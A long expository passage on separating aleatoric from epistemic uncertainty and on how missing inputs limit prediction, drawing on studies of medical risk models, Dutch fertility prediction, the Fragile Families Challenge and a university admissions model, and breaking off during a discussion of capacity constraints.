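The correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods. (*Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, which shares an author with the benchmark, gives the range as 0.8 to 0.999.) On CIFAR-10, a dataset of much smaller images, it was at least 0.88 for eleven of the twelve. An image with a high aleatoric estimate therefore nearly always had a high epistemic one too. The aleatoric estimates were also about as good as the epistemic ones at detecting unfamiliar images, a task that epistemic estimates are supposed to handle.

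Some correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous photographs are also rarer in the training data. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. When they paired a measure of how far a photograph is from the training data with the entropy of an ordinary network, the correlation was only 0.15. This suggests that the problem comes from the decomposition formulas rather than the photographs. It also occurs in wildfire forecasting, where the rank correlation reached 0.91 for one Bayesian network (*Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting*, 2025).

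In *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024), De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues object that a high correlation between the two estimates doesn't prove that they fail to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. If the hardest cases are also the noisiest, accurate estimates will rise and fall together. De Jong and colleagues therefore changed one kind at a time. They varied epistemic uncertainty by training models on between 1% and 100% of the data, and aleatoric uncertainty by giving random labels to a growing share of the training cases.

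With the entropy decomposition, the epistemic estimate behaved fairly well. It fell as the training data grew and changed only a little as the labels became noisier. The aleatoric estimate did worse, since it generally rose with the amount of training data even though the noise in the data had not changed. None of the methods separated the two kinds perfectly. This test is more careful than a correlation, and its result is less discouraging, but the effect of a missing letter shows up in the aleatoric estimate, which is the weaker of the two.

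Newer methods are designed to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) trains one part of a model to predict reducible errors and another to predict how ambiguous a case is, and finds a much lower correlation between the two estimates on five datasets. A college using such a method would still not detect that letters are missing, because a model without letters cannot distinguish an applicant whose letter decides the result from one whose result is partly luck.

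### How a poor model inflates the aleatoric estimate

An unsuitable model can have the same effect as a missing input. In a paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2026), in *Position*, argue that the standard epistemic estimates are "fundamentally incomplete". They list five sources of epistemic uncertainty:

- The type of model may be unable to represent the true relationship.
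- Limited data, and the techniques that keep a model from fitting noise, may push its predictions systematically in one direction.
- Another sample of training cases would have produced a different model.
- Another random start would have, too.
- The new cases may come from a different population than the training cases.

A deep ensemble covers only the random starts, because all its networks share the same type, the same training techniques and the same data.

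Jiménez and colleagues' main example uses invented data with a single input between 0 and 1. The outcome follows a rapidly oscillating curve with almost no noise at low input values, and a smooth curve with a lot of noise at high values. They trained a deep ensemble in which each network predicts both the outcome and the amount of noise around it. At the low end, the networks all smoothed over the oscillations in much the same way, so the epistemic estimate stayed low. Their predictions there were also wrong, and the aleatoric estimate included the errors. It was, in effect, the true noise plus the square of the systematic error, which put it far above the true value of almost zero. A better model would have helped most at the low end, but someone relying on the two estimates would have concluded the opposite.

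The same thing can happen with admissions data. Suppose the college admits 60% of applicants whose grades rose during school and 10% of those whose grades fell, and that 40% of a group had rising grades. The records contain the grades for every year, but all five models use only the average. Their scores would again be near 0.30, with estimates of about 0.0002 for epistemic uncertainty and 0.2098 for aleatoric. This time the college could remove the 0.06 of uncertainty with data it already has.

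Jiménez and colleagues also measured how much variance a deep ensemble leaves out. They drew 20 sets of training data from the same source and trained ten networks on each, so the results varied with the sample as well as the random start. The variance across all 200 networks was larger than the ensemble's epistemic estimate. Bootstrapping, which retrains networks on random resamples of one data set, did not eliminate the difference.

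Even very flexible networks, which can represent almost any relationship, remain biased in practice, because training them on limited data requires techniques that restrain them, and those techniques introduce bias of their own. Jiménez and colleagues accept that the first of their five sources vanishes for such networks, but they advise treating an epistemic estimate as a lower bound and checking for bias separately, with held-out cases or the judgement of people who know the field.

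### One patient and 59,400 models

The ovarian cancer study by Barreñada and colleagues illustrates how much a typical estimate can leave out. They set aside 100 real patients from Leuven and estimated each one's risk of a malignant tumour from six inputs: age, the tumour's diameter, its proportion of solid tissue, the blood marker CA125, whether both ovaries had tumours, and whether the tumour had small growths with a blood supply.

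The researchers combined 33 modelling choices, such as different kinds of regression and decision trees, with 6 ways to measure the tumour or deal with missing values and 3 hospitals that supplied the training patients, which made 594 combinations. They trained each combination on 100 random samples, for a total of 59,400 models, and did this with training samples of 400, 2,000 and 10,000 patients. For comparison, they also trained 100 models that differed only in the random sample.

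| Training patients | Mean 95% range of one patient's risk, samples vary | Mean 95% range, everything varies | Models that disagree with the majority decision, samples vary | Models that disagree, everything varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 6% | 12% |
| 2,000 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 2% | 11% |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.39 | 1% | 11% |

The 95% range is the width of the interval containing the middle 95% of the estimates for one patient. The decision is whether to recommend surgery, and the study used a 10% risk threshold for it.

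With 10,000 training patients, an analyst who varied only the sample would conclude that a patient's risk was known to within a few percentage points. Varying the modelling choices and hospitals as well makes the range almost ten times as wide, and larger samples hardly reduce it. Yet the typical model is very good at distinguishing malignant from benign tumours. Given a random patient of each kind, it assigns the higher risk to the one with the malignant tumour about 93% of the time.

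Barreñada and colleagues argue that a hospital can justify using a model if it improves decisions across its patients as a whole, even if an equally useful model would give some of them very different risks. The typical model had positive clinical usefulness on the study's measure, although some of the 59,400 models had none. Their argument is fair for a hospital choosing a policy, but less satisfying for a patient whose operation depends on which model the hospital bought. They say that doctors should discuss this uncertainty with patients and use the score to inform the decision rather than determine it.

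All the models used the same six inputs, so the range of 0.39 does not include uncertainty from inputs they all lacked, such as a family history of cancer. Barreñada and colleagues believe they have probably underestimated the full uncertainty.

### Predictive multiplicity

*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) examines predictive multiplicity, the disagreement between equally accurate models, in medicine. Because of this disagreement, a patient's diagnosis can depend on an arbitrary choice between models. The paper finds less multiplicity among larger models when the extra size makes them more accurate. Ensembles that give no prediction when their members disagree also reduce it.

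Chance in the past outcomes is another source. *Observational Multiplicity* (2025) points out that the training data contain only one of the sets of outcomes that could plausibly have occurred. If a college admitted 30 of 100 applicants with the same inputs last year, it could easily have admitted 35 by chance, and a model trained on those results would have given the next such applicant a score of 0.35 instead of 0.30.

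Equally accurate models can disagree often or never, so the existence of many such models (multiplicity) doesn't by itself show how serious the problem is. Two models that each classify 80% of applicants correctly will never disagree if they make the same mistakes, but will disagree about 40% of applicants if they make entirely different ones. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), on models that predict reoffending after release from prison, makes this point and concludes that multiplicity may be far less severe than a worst-case analysis implies.

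When equally accurate models give the same case very different scores (high multiplicity), the individual score is unreliable, but similar scores don't show that the inputs are complete.

### Tests that can reveal a missing input

The easiest test is to plot a learning curve, which requires no new information about anyone. The analyst trains the model on growing numbers of past cases and plots its error on cases it hasn't seen. If the model predicts the average outcome of *n* past applicants with the same inputs, its expected squared error is 0.21 + 0.21/*n*, which is 0.231 with 10 past applicants, 0.2121 with 100 and 0.2102 with 1,000.

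More cases would help only if the learning curve is still falling. When it is flat, the analyst can't tell from the curve whether the remaining error comes from chance, a missing input or a model that is too rigid. Rigidity is a less likely explanation if the curves for several very different types of model all flatten at the same level.

**Comparing near-identical cases.** Two applicants with identical inputs and different results prove only that the inputs don't determine the result. The comparison is more informative if someone with more information than the model also judged each case. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) turn this into a statistical test in *Auditing for Human Expertise* and apply it to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or gut. Hospitals commonly assess such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which uses nine facts, including blood pressure,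 pulse and haemoglobin. The score doesn't include whether the patient takes blood thinners, which a physician can ask about.

Alur and colleagues matched 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine facts. Most pairs were uninformative because the physicians had made the same decision about both patients or both patients had the same outcome. In the remaining 44 pairs, the physicians had admitted one patient and sent the other home, and only one of the two went on to need urgent treatment, return to hospital or die. If the physicians had been responding only to the nine facts and to irrelevant details, they would have admitted the right patient in about half of these pairs, but they did so in 42. The test detected that the physicians were using relevant information beyond the nine facts, even though their decisions were less accurate overall than a simple cut-off on the score.

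This is strong evidence that physicians were using relevant information that was missing from the score. It doesn't show what that information was or how much a model would gain from it. A negative result would be harder to interpret, because physicians might have overlooked a fact that mattered or used it badly. Alur and colleagues say that their test ignores the possibility that a decision changes the outcome, as when admission to hospital prevents a death. They also say that their matching procedure doesn't suit data with very many inputs, where close matches are rare.

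A college would have to adapt the test, because the outcome it predicts, admission, is itself a human decision. It could use a separate judgement, such as an interviewer's rating, and check across matched pairs whether the higher-rated applicant was admitted more often.

Having two people judge each case independently can measure the effect of information that they can see and the model lacks. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical version of the sorted and lottery pools, in which a model assigns each X-ray in a group a 50% chance of showing a bone that needs a cast. Two doctors who judge the scans independently will disagree on about half of them if every scan is ambiguous, but on none if each scan clearly shows the answer.

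The same idea gives a number for the letters. If two committees independently decide every file in the group with a score of 0.30, the probability that both admit an applicant is

0.4 × 0.60² + 0.6 × 0.10² = 0.15.

If nothing relevant were missing, the probability that both decisions are positive would be 0.30², or 0.09. The actual probability is 0.06 higher. This difference is the covariance of the two decisions, and it equals the part of the variance that the letter accounts for.

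Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, build a training method on this fact. They train a model to predict pairs of answers, letting it "cheat" by using the first answer to predict the second. If the inputs contained everything relevant, the first answer would add nothing. In the admissions example, the first committee's decision to admit raises the probability that the second will admit from 0.30 to 0.50, so the inputs lack relevant information. Multiplying this rise of 0.20 by the original 0.30 gives the same 0.06. Johnson and colleagues note that with only one answer per case, nobody can generally tell how close a model's probabilities are to the true ones without making assumptions about how the answers are produced.

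The machine learning conference NeurIPS ran such an experiment in 2021 by sending a sample of submitted papers to two committees. According to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field* (2023), the committees accepted 22.7% of these papers on average and disagreed on 23.0% of them. If they had accepted the same share at random, they would have disagreed on about 35%. The covariance calculation implies that roughly 35% of the variance in the decisions came from features of the papers that influenced both committees, and the other 65% from differences between the committees. A model predicting one committee's decisions could in principle explain the variance that came from the papers, but more information about the papers would not help it explain the rest.

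The test doesn't show which input is missing. If the committees also read essays, the covariance includes the essays' effect. In the earlier example where an excellent essay raises some applicants to a 90% chance, the covariance would then be 0.096 instead of 0.06. The decisions also have to be independent, since a second committee that knows the first one's verdict may follow it. The test works only for outcomes that people can produce twice, and a borrower repays or defaults on a loan only once. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge this limit for health outcomes, and they regard it as part of the problem rather than a defect of their method.

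**Adding the input for a subsample.** The most direct test is to collect the missing input for some past cases and see whether predictions improve. *Reducing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty through Multi-modal Data Acquisition* (2025) distinguishes this from the more familiar practice of collecting more cases. A college could pull a random sample of old files, have readers grade the letters, and train one model with the grades and one without. It would then compare the models' errors on applicants neither was trained on. In the example, the average squared error should fall by 0.06. With 400 applicants in the comparison, the standard error of that reduction would be about 0.01, so the college could detect the effect without digitising its whole archive.

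The sample has to be random. If the college graded letters only for borderline applicants, it would learn how much letters improve predictions only for that group. A small sample may also understate the benefit, because the model with letters has more to learn from the same number of cases.

If the error falls, the college knows that the letters matter and by how much. If it doesn't, the letters may be irrelevant, or the readers may have graded the wrong thing, such as a letter's warmth when the committee cared about how well the teacher knew the applicant. Even if the error falls, the college still doesn't know what the remaining 0.15 consists of. It can repeat the test with essays and then with interviews, and each may lower the error further, but it can't test a fact that nobody wrote down.

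## How much unpredictability comes from missing information and how much from chance?

Researchers can only roughly estimate how much unpredictability comes from missing information and how much from chance. The best attempt is a study of births in the Netherlands. Chance in conception and pregnancy limits how accurately any model could predict births, but the best models still fall short of that limit. In the same study, a model that used only people's plans to have children did about as well as the best model built on government records of millions of people. American studies have found other life outcomes much less predictable, and they can't show how much of the remaining error comes from chance.

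### Predicting births in the Netherlands

PreFer, short for "Predicting Fertility in the Netherlands", was a competition to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a new child between 2021 and 2023, using only data from 2020 or earlier. In *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register*, Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) report that 147 researchers took part, using methods ranging from logistic regression to a large language model.

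The competition used two data sources. One was the LISS panel, a Dutch household survey with more than 30,000 variables on subjects such as health, values, relationships and plans for children. The organisers knew the outcome for 1,382 of its respondents. The other source was the Dutch population registers, which record the income, jobs, education, addresses and relatives of about six million people in this age range. The organisers left out medical records because they were too sensitive. They kept back about 30% of the people from each source to test the models.

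Accuracy is a poor measure for an uncommon outcome. Only 15% of the people in the registers had a child, so a model that predicted no births at all would be right about 85% of them, and the best register model was right about 87%. The organisers therefore ranked models by F1, which combines two other measures. Precision is the share of predicted births that happened, and recall is the share of actual births that the model predicted. F1 is their harmonic mean,

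F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which is 1 for perfect predictions and low if either measure is low. The table converts the results of the best models into counts per 1,000 people.

| | Best survey model | Best register model |
|---|---|---|
| People who had a child | 220 | 150 |
| Births the model predicted | 145 | 96 |
| Births it missed | 75 | 54 |
| Predicted births that didn't happen | 14 | 79 |
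| Precision | 91% | 55% |
| Recall | 66% | 64% |
| F1 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| R² | 0.53 | 0.35 |

R² is the share of the squared error that a model removes, compared with giving everyone the average rate as a score. It is 0 for a model that does no better than the average and 1 for a perfect one. Unlike F1, it uses the scores themselves rather than yes-or-no predictions. The survey model left 47% of the squared error and the register model left 65%.

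The two F1 values aren't directly comparable, because 22% of the survey respondents had a child and only 15% of the people in the registers did. The survey has too many births because the researchers knew the outcome for respondents who reported a birth in 2021 and then dropped out, but not for those who dropped out without reporting one. A higher birth rate raises F1 even when a model is no better at distinguishing people who will have a child from those who won't. For example, if the register model still identified 64% of births and wrongly flagged 9% of everyone else, its F1 would be about 0.65 in a population with the survey's birth rate.

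Sivak and colleagues corrected for the difference in two steps. They first used the registers to fill in missing outcomes in the survey's training data, which lowered the birth rate there to 15%. The retrained model had an F1 of 0.68. They then also removed births at random from the test data until the rate matched, and F1 fell to 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.56 to 0.69). A simpler comparison uses both models to predict outcomes for the same people. On the survey's test set, the average squared error was 0.09 for the retrained survey model and 0.12 for the register model. The survey's advantage is real but smaller than in the headline figures. Part of it may come from training and testing on the same kind of people, those who stay in a survey panel.

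### The missing question about plans

The registers don't record whether people want children. The survey asked respondents whether they expected to have more children and within how many years. Sivak and colleagues trained a logistic regression on these two answers alone, and it had an F1 of 0.64 and an R² of 0.38. The best register model had an R² of 0.35 after training on about four million people. The samples differ, so the comparison is rough, but the two survey questions predicted about as well as the registers. Only 38% of the models teams submitted for the survey beat the logistic regression.

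The researchers also removed the intentions questions from two survey models and retrained them. The best model's F1 fell from 0.76 to 0.65. The other model's F1 fell further, from 0.71 to 0.54, even though it could use all the survey variables from 2017 to 2020 and so had the best chance of finding substitutes for the missing answers. The test set had only 395 people, so the size of these drops is uncertain, but they suggest that a missing input can matter a great deal even when a model has thousands of others.

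Respondents who were expecting a baby, or whose partner was, could say so when answering these questions, so some of the benefit comes from knowing about existing pregnancies rather than plans. The answers also predict behaviour imperfectly. People who hoped for a child within three years were much less likely to have one in time than people who hoped for one within a year or two. Sivak and colleagues suggest that some people in the three-year group had not started trying or did not yet have a partner.

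Training on more people would not have made up for the missing answers. The register model improved very little beyond about 100,000 training cases, and the survey model improved little beyond about 1,000. Very different methods also reached similar results on the registers, where a language model and a transformer trained on life histories both had an F1 of 0.57. The five best register models all missed the same 21% of the people who had a child. A flat learning curve can't show whether the remaining error comes from missing inputs or from chance, but these results make too few cases or a poor choice of method less likely explanations.

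Adding the register model's score as an input to a version of the survey model raised its F1 from 0.63 to 0.68. When the register model used only the kinds of information already in the survey, F1 reached 0.65. So the gain seems to come partly from the registers' size and partly from facts the survey lacked, although differences this small are hard to measure on a few hundred people.

### A ceiling from the biology of reproduction

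To estimate the role of chance, Sivak and colleagues simulated births in an artificial population. They drew repeatedly from 1,231 real women in the survey and copied each one's age, partnership status and intentions. The simulation then followed simple rules:

- A woman with a partner who wanted a child within three years tried to conceive every month.
- Her monthly chance of conceiving depended on her age and on a level of fertility that the simulation drew at random for her.
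- Each pregnancy had some chance, depending on her age, of ending in a live birth.
- A woman without a partner had no children.
- A woman with a partner but no wish for a child within three years had none either, unless the simulation assigned her a birth from contraceptive failure.

The researchers trained a model on the simulated births with age, partnership status and intentions as inputs. Nothing else influences what people in the simulation try to do, so the model's errors come only from the randomness the researchers built into the simulation. Its F1 is therefore an upper limit for predictions in a world that follows the simulation's rules.

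The result depends heavily on the share of births that result from contraceptive failure. About 17% of births in the Netherlands are unplanned, but many of these may result from using contraception incorrectly or not at all, which a model might partly predict from a person's circumstances. The researchers therefore tried shares between 1% and 17%.

| Share of births from contraceptive failure | Survey ceiling (F1) | Distance above the best survey model | Register ceiling (F1) | Distance above the best register model |
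|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.96 | 0.37 |
| 17% | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.29 |

On these figures, the simulated chance accounts for between a quarter and three fifths of the gap between the survey model's F1 and a perfect score, and between about a tenth and three tenths of the gap for the register model. These are shares of a gap in F1, not of the variance, so they don't correspond exactly to the variance split for a missing letter. The survey range is also uncertain because the confidence interval for the best survey model (0.68 to 0.83) overlaps the one for the lower ceiling (0.81 to 0.92), so the room for improvement could be very small.

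The remaining gap includes missing information, learning error and any kind of chance that the simulation left out. But it is large enough for missing inputs to matter. Without the intentions questions, the best survey model's score fell by 0.11, about as much as it would rise if the model reached the lower ceiling.

Sivak and colleagues acknowledge that some of what they count as chance may be epistemic. Genes and exposure to pollution affect fertility and the risk of miscarriage, and future models might include them. In the simulation, each woman also has her own level of fertility, which is fixed before the three years begin but hidden from the model, so they count the effect of this missing input as chance when they estimate the ceiling.

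Suppose that half of the couples trying for a child have a 25% chance of conceiving each month and the other half have a 3% chance. To have a baby within three years, a couple who aren't yet expecting must conceive in roughly the first 27 months. If every pregnancy leads to a birth, nearly all of the first group will have a child in time, compared with 56% of the second. A model that can't distinguish the groups would give every couple a score of 78%, and the variance of the outcome would be 0.17. Knowing each couple's group would remove about 0.05 of that variance, or 28%. The rest depends on when each couple conceives, and predicting that might require data about individual cells and menstrual cycles. The researchers think such data will probably remain unavailable, which would make much of the remaining uncertainty irreducible in practice, even if it isn't in principle.

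Other simplifications make the ceiling too high. People in the simulation never change their minds about having a child, and those who want one start trying at once and keep trying for three years. In reality, couples wait, separate or give up. Among women in the survey who had a partner and said they expected no more children, 12 of 337 had a child within three years. The simulation also leaves out luck in finding a partner, keeping a job or staying healthy. The researchers think the ceiling is more likely to be too high than too low. That seems reasonable, but no one has measured the errors in either direction, so 0.86 to 0.94 is best read as an estimate under the stated assumptions.

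### School grades and the interviews with 40 families

Before PreFer, the best-known test of this kind was the Fragile Families Challenge, described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020). It used the study of American children that supplied the earlier examples of Lola, Hennessey and Charles. 160 teams predicted six outcomes at age 15 from thousands of survey answers collected between birth and age nine. The best R² for school grades was 0.19, which means that the model removed 19% of the squared error but reduced the typical error by only 10%. The best models were only slightly better than a simple regression on four variables chosen by an expert. Prediction error depended much more on which family a team was predicting than on the technique the team used.

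To find out why, Lundberg and colleagues went back to 40 of the families and interviewed family members, conducting 114 interviews in all. The published version of their study is *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024). They deliberately included many children whose grades were far above or far below the best model's prediction. The main interviewer didn't know the children's grades or the predictions, which reduced the temptation to look for a story that fitted the result.

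Lundberg and colleagues start by writing the average squared error of any prediction as the sum of irreducible error and learning error:

average squared error = E[Var(*Y* | *X*)] + E[(*f*(*X*) − E[*Y* | *X*])²].

Here *f*(*X*) is the prediction from the inputs *X*. A better method can reduce only the second term, the learning error. Reducing the first term requires changing the task, for example by adding inputs or predicting less far ahead.

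The interviews suggested three sources of irreducible error. The first was events that happened after the last survey the models could use. Bella (a pseudonym) had a stable early childhood, but then her father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and Bella began to struggle at school and eventually dropped out. The second was relevant facts that existed by the time of that survey, but that the survey had no questions about, such as the help Lola got from a neighbour in getting ready for school. The third was imperfect measurement. Hennessey's relationship with her mother was far worse than the lowest available answer could express.

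Lundberg and colleagues did not find a small set of extra questions that they thought would have greatly improved the predictions. The important facts differed from family to family. One boy's landlord took an interest in the family and built a gym in the basement because the boy loved fitness. A wealthy family from another state mentored a different child starting in middle school, after the last survey that the models could use. A question about helpful landlords might improve the prediction for only one child in a thousand.

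Such questions also make learning harder. With 1,000 inputs, a linear model with all pairwise interactions has 500,500 parameters, and the Challenge had only 2,121 training cases. Extra questions might therefore increase the learning error by at least as much as they reduce the irreducible error.

This is good evidence about the kinds of information that models lack, but nobody knows how much of the 81% of error left by the best model came from learning error, from facts missing at age nine or from later events. The interviews also can't prove that a particular event caused a child's grades. Another difficulty is that the study recorded grades for only one term. Charles did badly that term but well in the following years, so an average over several years would have been closer to what a model could predict.

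### Hundreds of outcomes from the same data

School grades might be unusually hard to predict. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, checked this by predicting 484 outcomes at age 15 from the same study, including health, money, friendships and behaviour. They prepared more than 15,000 inputs and trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome. They then chose the model that looked best and tested it on families whose data they had not used to choose it.

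The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than predicting the average for everyone. The chosen models had a median gain in R² of 0.01 over a regression on a single input, the one most closely related to the outcome in the training data. Even among the most predictable tenth of outcomes, where the median R² was 0.35, the median gain was only 0.06.

A few outcomes were much more predictable. R² was 0.63 for whether the child's main carer was married to the other biological parent, 0.62 for the child's height and 0.53 for household income. Height was one of the few outcomes for which the complex procedure seemed much better than the one-input model, which used only the child's sex and had an R² of 0.33. A two-input model that added the child's height percentile at age nine matched the complex procedure.

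Outcomes that combined several survey answers were somewhat easier to predict than others, with a median R² of 0.06 compared with 0.02. Cantrell and colleagues had expected this, because chance influences on one answer tend to cancel out in an average. Some of the apparent chance in a life outcome therefore comes from how narrowly researchers define it.

For the five outcomes that also appeared in the Fragile Families Challenge, the automated procedure's results were close to those of the winning teams. However, the researchers have used only about 2,100 of the 4,242 families in their sample, holding back the other half for a final check, so learning error may explain much of the poor performance. They also have not yet tested some newer methods designed for small data sets. A median R² of 0.03 shows how well common methods predict with these data, but it does not mean that the other 97%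 of the variance is chance.

### Would more inputs fix prediction?

Yan and Rahal object to treating results like these as evidence that lives are unpredictable. They argue that nobody can know how close a model is to the limit, because nobody can say what future researchers will be able to measure. For instance, it has only recently become practical to collect data on chemical changes to DNA that affect how genes work. They also list errors that better measurement of the target could remove. They worry that people will give up on predictions that might one day help prevent bad outcomes.

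Yan and Rahal are right that a low R² doesn't establish a permanent limit. PreFer comes closer to estimating one because it bases its ceiling on knowledge of conception and pregnancy as well as on the failure of existing models. Both are among its many authors, and the paper is similarly cautious about calling the ceiling irreducible. But an institution that scores people today has to use the information it can get now, and the possibility that someone will eventually measure the missing facts doesn't make its current scores more accurate.

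The evidence supports adding one well-chosen input more than adding thousands of general ones. The most useful inputs, a person's plan to have a child and an earlier measurement of the same child's height, were closely related to the outcomes they predicted. For most of the 484 outcomes, thousands of other facts about a family's circumstances added little to the best single input. Grades may have no comparable input because they depend on many small influences and on events that no one could report in advance.

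Predictions also tend to get worse the further ahead the outcome is. The best register model in PreFer caught a smaller share of the births that came later in the three-year period, and that share fell fastest in the first few months. Lifespan is an extreme case, since death may come decades after the inputs are recorded. *Structured Inequality, Uncertain Lifespans* reports an R² of 0.013 for predictions of age at death from basic social and demographic facts. N-IUSSP's *Can we really predict individual-level longevity?* explains that average lifespans differ by about three years between educational or income groups, while ages at death within each group are spread over more than 25 years.

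These studies cover only a few populations and methods, so their results may not carry over to other scores. Cantrell and colleagues note that American social service agencies often predict only weeks or months ahead, which should be easier than predicting six years ahead. Agencies may also have records on many more people, though with less detail about each. But they have to apply their models to later years, when the patterns in the old data may have changed, whereas the researchers trained and tested their models on children of the same age in the same survey wave.

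College admission differs even more from these outcomes. Admissions officers decide within months, based largely on a file that already exists. Their decision can depend on a letter in the file that the model wasn't given, but not on a death in the family two years later. A low R² for teenagers' grades is therefore weak evidence about how predictable an admission decision would be to someone with the whole file.

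## What can an admissions score say when letters and essays are missing?

An admissions score made without letters and essays can help a college find most of the applicants it will admit, and so decide what to read first. The score is much less reliable for any one applicant, partly because the documents are missing, but also because readers disagree about the same application and limited places make each decision depend on who else applies. Studies of letters and essays have mostly found that they add little to predictions, although several of these studies measured the text crudely.

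### A model trained on past decisions

Lee and colleagues built an admissions model for a selective American university. The university had long used scores from the SAT and ACT, the two main college entrance tests, to sort applications into top, middle and bottom pools. The pools set the order of reading, and people reviewed every application. When the university made the tests optional during the COVID-19 pandemic, it needed another way to sort applications.

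Lee and colleagues used 13,248 applications from the 2019–20 cycle. They left out recruited athletes, whom the university had chosen before they applied. The university admitted 28.1% of the 1,508 early applicants, who must enrol if admitted, and 9.4% of the other 11,740.

The inputs came from the Common Application, a form that many American colleges share. They included grades, class rank, optional subject tests, intended major, family background, gender and ethnicity. Of the 1,434 input columns, 375 recorded words and word pairs from applicants' descriptions of their activities and honours. Lee and colleagues left out SAT and ACT results to imitate a year in which the tests were optional. Their model used gradient-boosted decision trees, a method that adds together many small trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. They trained it on 80% of the applications and tested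 it on the other 2,650, including 309 from admitted applicants.

The university's test-based top pool contained 1,509 of those 2,650 applicants. For a fair comparison, Lee and colleagues formed their own top pool from the 1,509 applicants with the highest scores.

| How the top pool was chosen | Share of all admitted applicants in the pool | Underrepresented minorities in the pool | Women in the pool |
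|---|---|---|---|
| SAT and ACT results | 82.5% | 8.7% | 28.6% |
| Model | 91.9% | 22.9% | 40.0% |
| Model with SAT and ACT results added | 92.6% | 20.3% | 40.8% |
| Model without personal background | 87.1% | 14.6% | 31.5% |

A random pool of this size would contain about 57% of the 309 admitted applicants. The test-based pool contained 255 of them, and the model's pool contained 284. The model's pool was also closer in demographic makeup to the admitted class, which was 26.9% underrepresented minorities and 45.3% women.

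Part of this advantage came from inputs that a college might no longer be able to use. Without race, gender, family income and similar facts, the model did not do significantly better than the test-based method. *Reassessing the Role of Standardized Tests in University Admissions* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) notes that since a 2023 Supreme Court decision, American universities generally can't lawfully consider characteristics such as race.

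Lee and colleagues also sorted the test applicants by score into ten equal pools. Each pool's average score was close to the share of its applicants the university admitted, with a correlation of 0.998 across the pools. The scores were therefore well calibrated for groups of about 265 people, at least within the year that supplied the training data.

### What the model lacked

The researchers had no access to some documents that the university processed separately, so the model had no letters from teachers or counsellors, school reports or transcripts. It had an applicant's grade average and current courses, but not the full record of earlier courses and grades.

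Applicants wrote one personal essay for the Common Application and two more essays for this university. The two university-specific essays were certainly missing, and the personal essay very probably was too, though this is harder to tell. Lee and colleagues list only the two university-specific essays as missing when they describe their data. They include the personal essay among the fields of the form and say that they considered everything on the form except identifying details. However, the only free text they describe converting into inputs is the descriptions of activities and honours. They later name "personal essays" among the missing documents, and they mention "college essays" in general in their list of limitations.

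Even if missing documents explain most of the model's uncertainty, letters and essays may not be the missing documents that matter most. A transcript showing hard courses and rising grades could matter as much as a letter of praise from a teacher.

### Does the spread of scores show epistemic uncertainty?

Most rejected applicants had scores near zero, but admitted applicants' scores were spread across the whole range. Lee and colleagues took this as a sign that the decisions depended largely on documents the model lacked, and concluded that the model's uncertainty was to a significant degree epistemic. Elsewhere in the paper they call this a conjecture.

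The same pattern would appear if no documents were missing and luck decided every case. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a college that admits by lottery, and 800 have a 3% chance, 150 have a 30% chance and 50 have an 80% chance. On average, the college admits 24, 45 and 40 people from the three groups. The admitted applicants are spread over all three scores, while 87% of the rejected applicants have the lowest one. A calibrated model will produce this pattern whenever most scores are low and some are high, so we can't tell from the plot whether the cause is unread letters or chance.

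Learning error could also explain some of the uncertainty. The training data contained only about 1,200 admitted applicants, fewer than the number of columns, and the researchers kept the software's default settings. Several more years of records might have improved the scores even without the letters.

The definition of the target also adds some uncertainty. Lee and colleagues counted applicants who withdrew or were waitlisted as rejected. A strong applicant who withdrew after an early offer from another college therefore counts as a rejection, and a glowing letter would not have helped the model predict that outcome.

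Inconsistent readers are probably a larger source of uncertainty. The best evidence comes from a pilot at the University of California, Berkeley, which Rothstein (2022) describes in *Qualitative information in undergraduate admissions*. Readers there rate each application "Yes", "Possible" or "No". Two readers rated each of about 10,000 applications without seeing any letters, and they agreed on 65%. If they had assigned the same numbers of each rating at random, they would have agreed on about 43%. Readers may be less consistent than the 65% suggests, because the later reader could see the earlier one's rating.

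These two readers disagreed about more than a third of the applications even though neither had letters. More facts about the applicant would not necessarily remove such disagreement. The Berkeley sample was mostly borderline cases, so agreement across all applicants is probably higher. At Lee and colleagues' university, staff read the applications repeatedly, which may have evened out some differences between readers.

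The conjecture is probably partly right, since the model lacked documents that the university considers crucial. But the evidence would be much the same if readers' inconsistency were the main cause. Independent second decisions on a sample of the files, like those in the NeurIPS experiment, could show whether the missing documents or the inconsistency matters more.

### Limited places

Admission also depends on the other applicants. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their model ignores this. In their example, a college that has admitted one cellist for its orchestra has less need of another, so a second cellist with an equally good file is less likely to be admitted.

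*Capacity Constraints Make Admissions Processes Less Predictable* (Dong, Garg and Dean, 2026) examines this problem in general and defines two properties of an admission rule. Instability is the largest number of existing applicants whose results can change when one new person applies. Variability is the number of different admitted applicants who could lose their place, depending on who the new person is.

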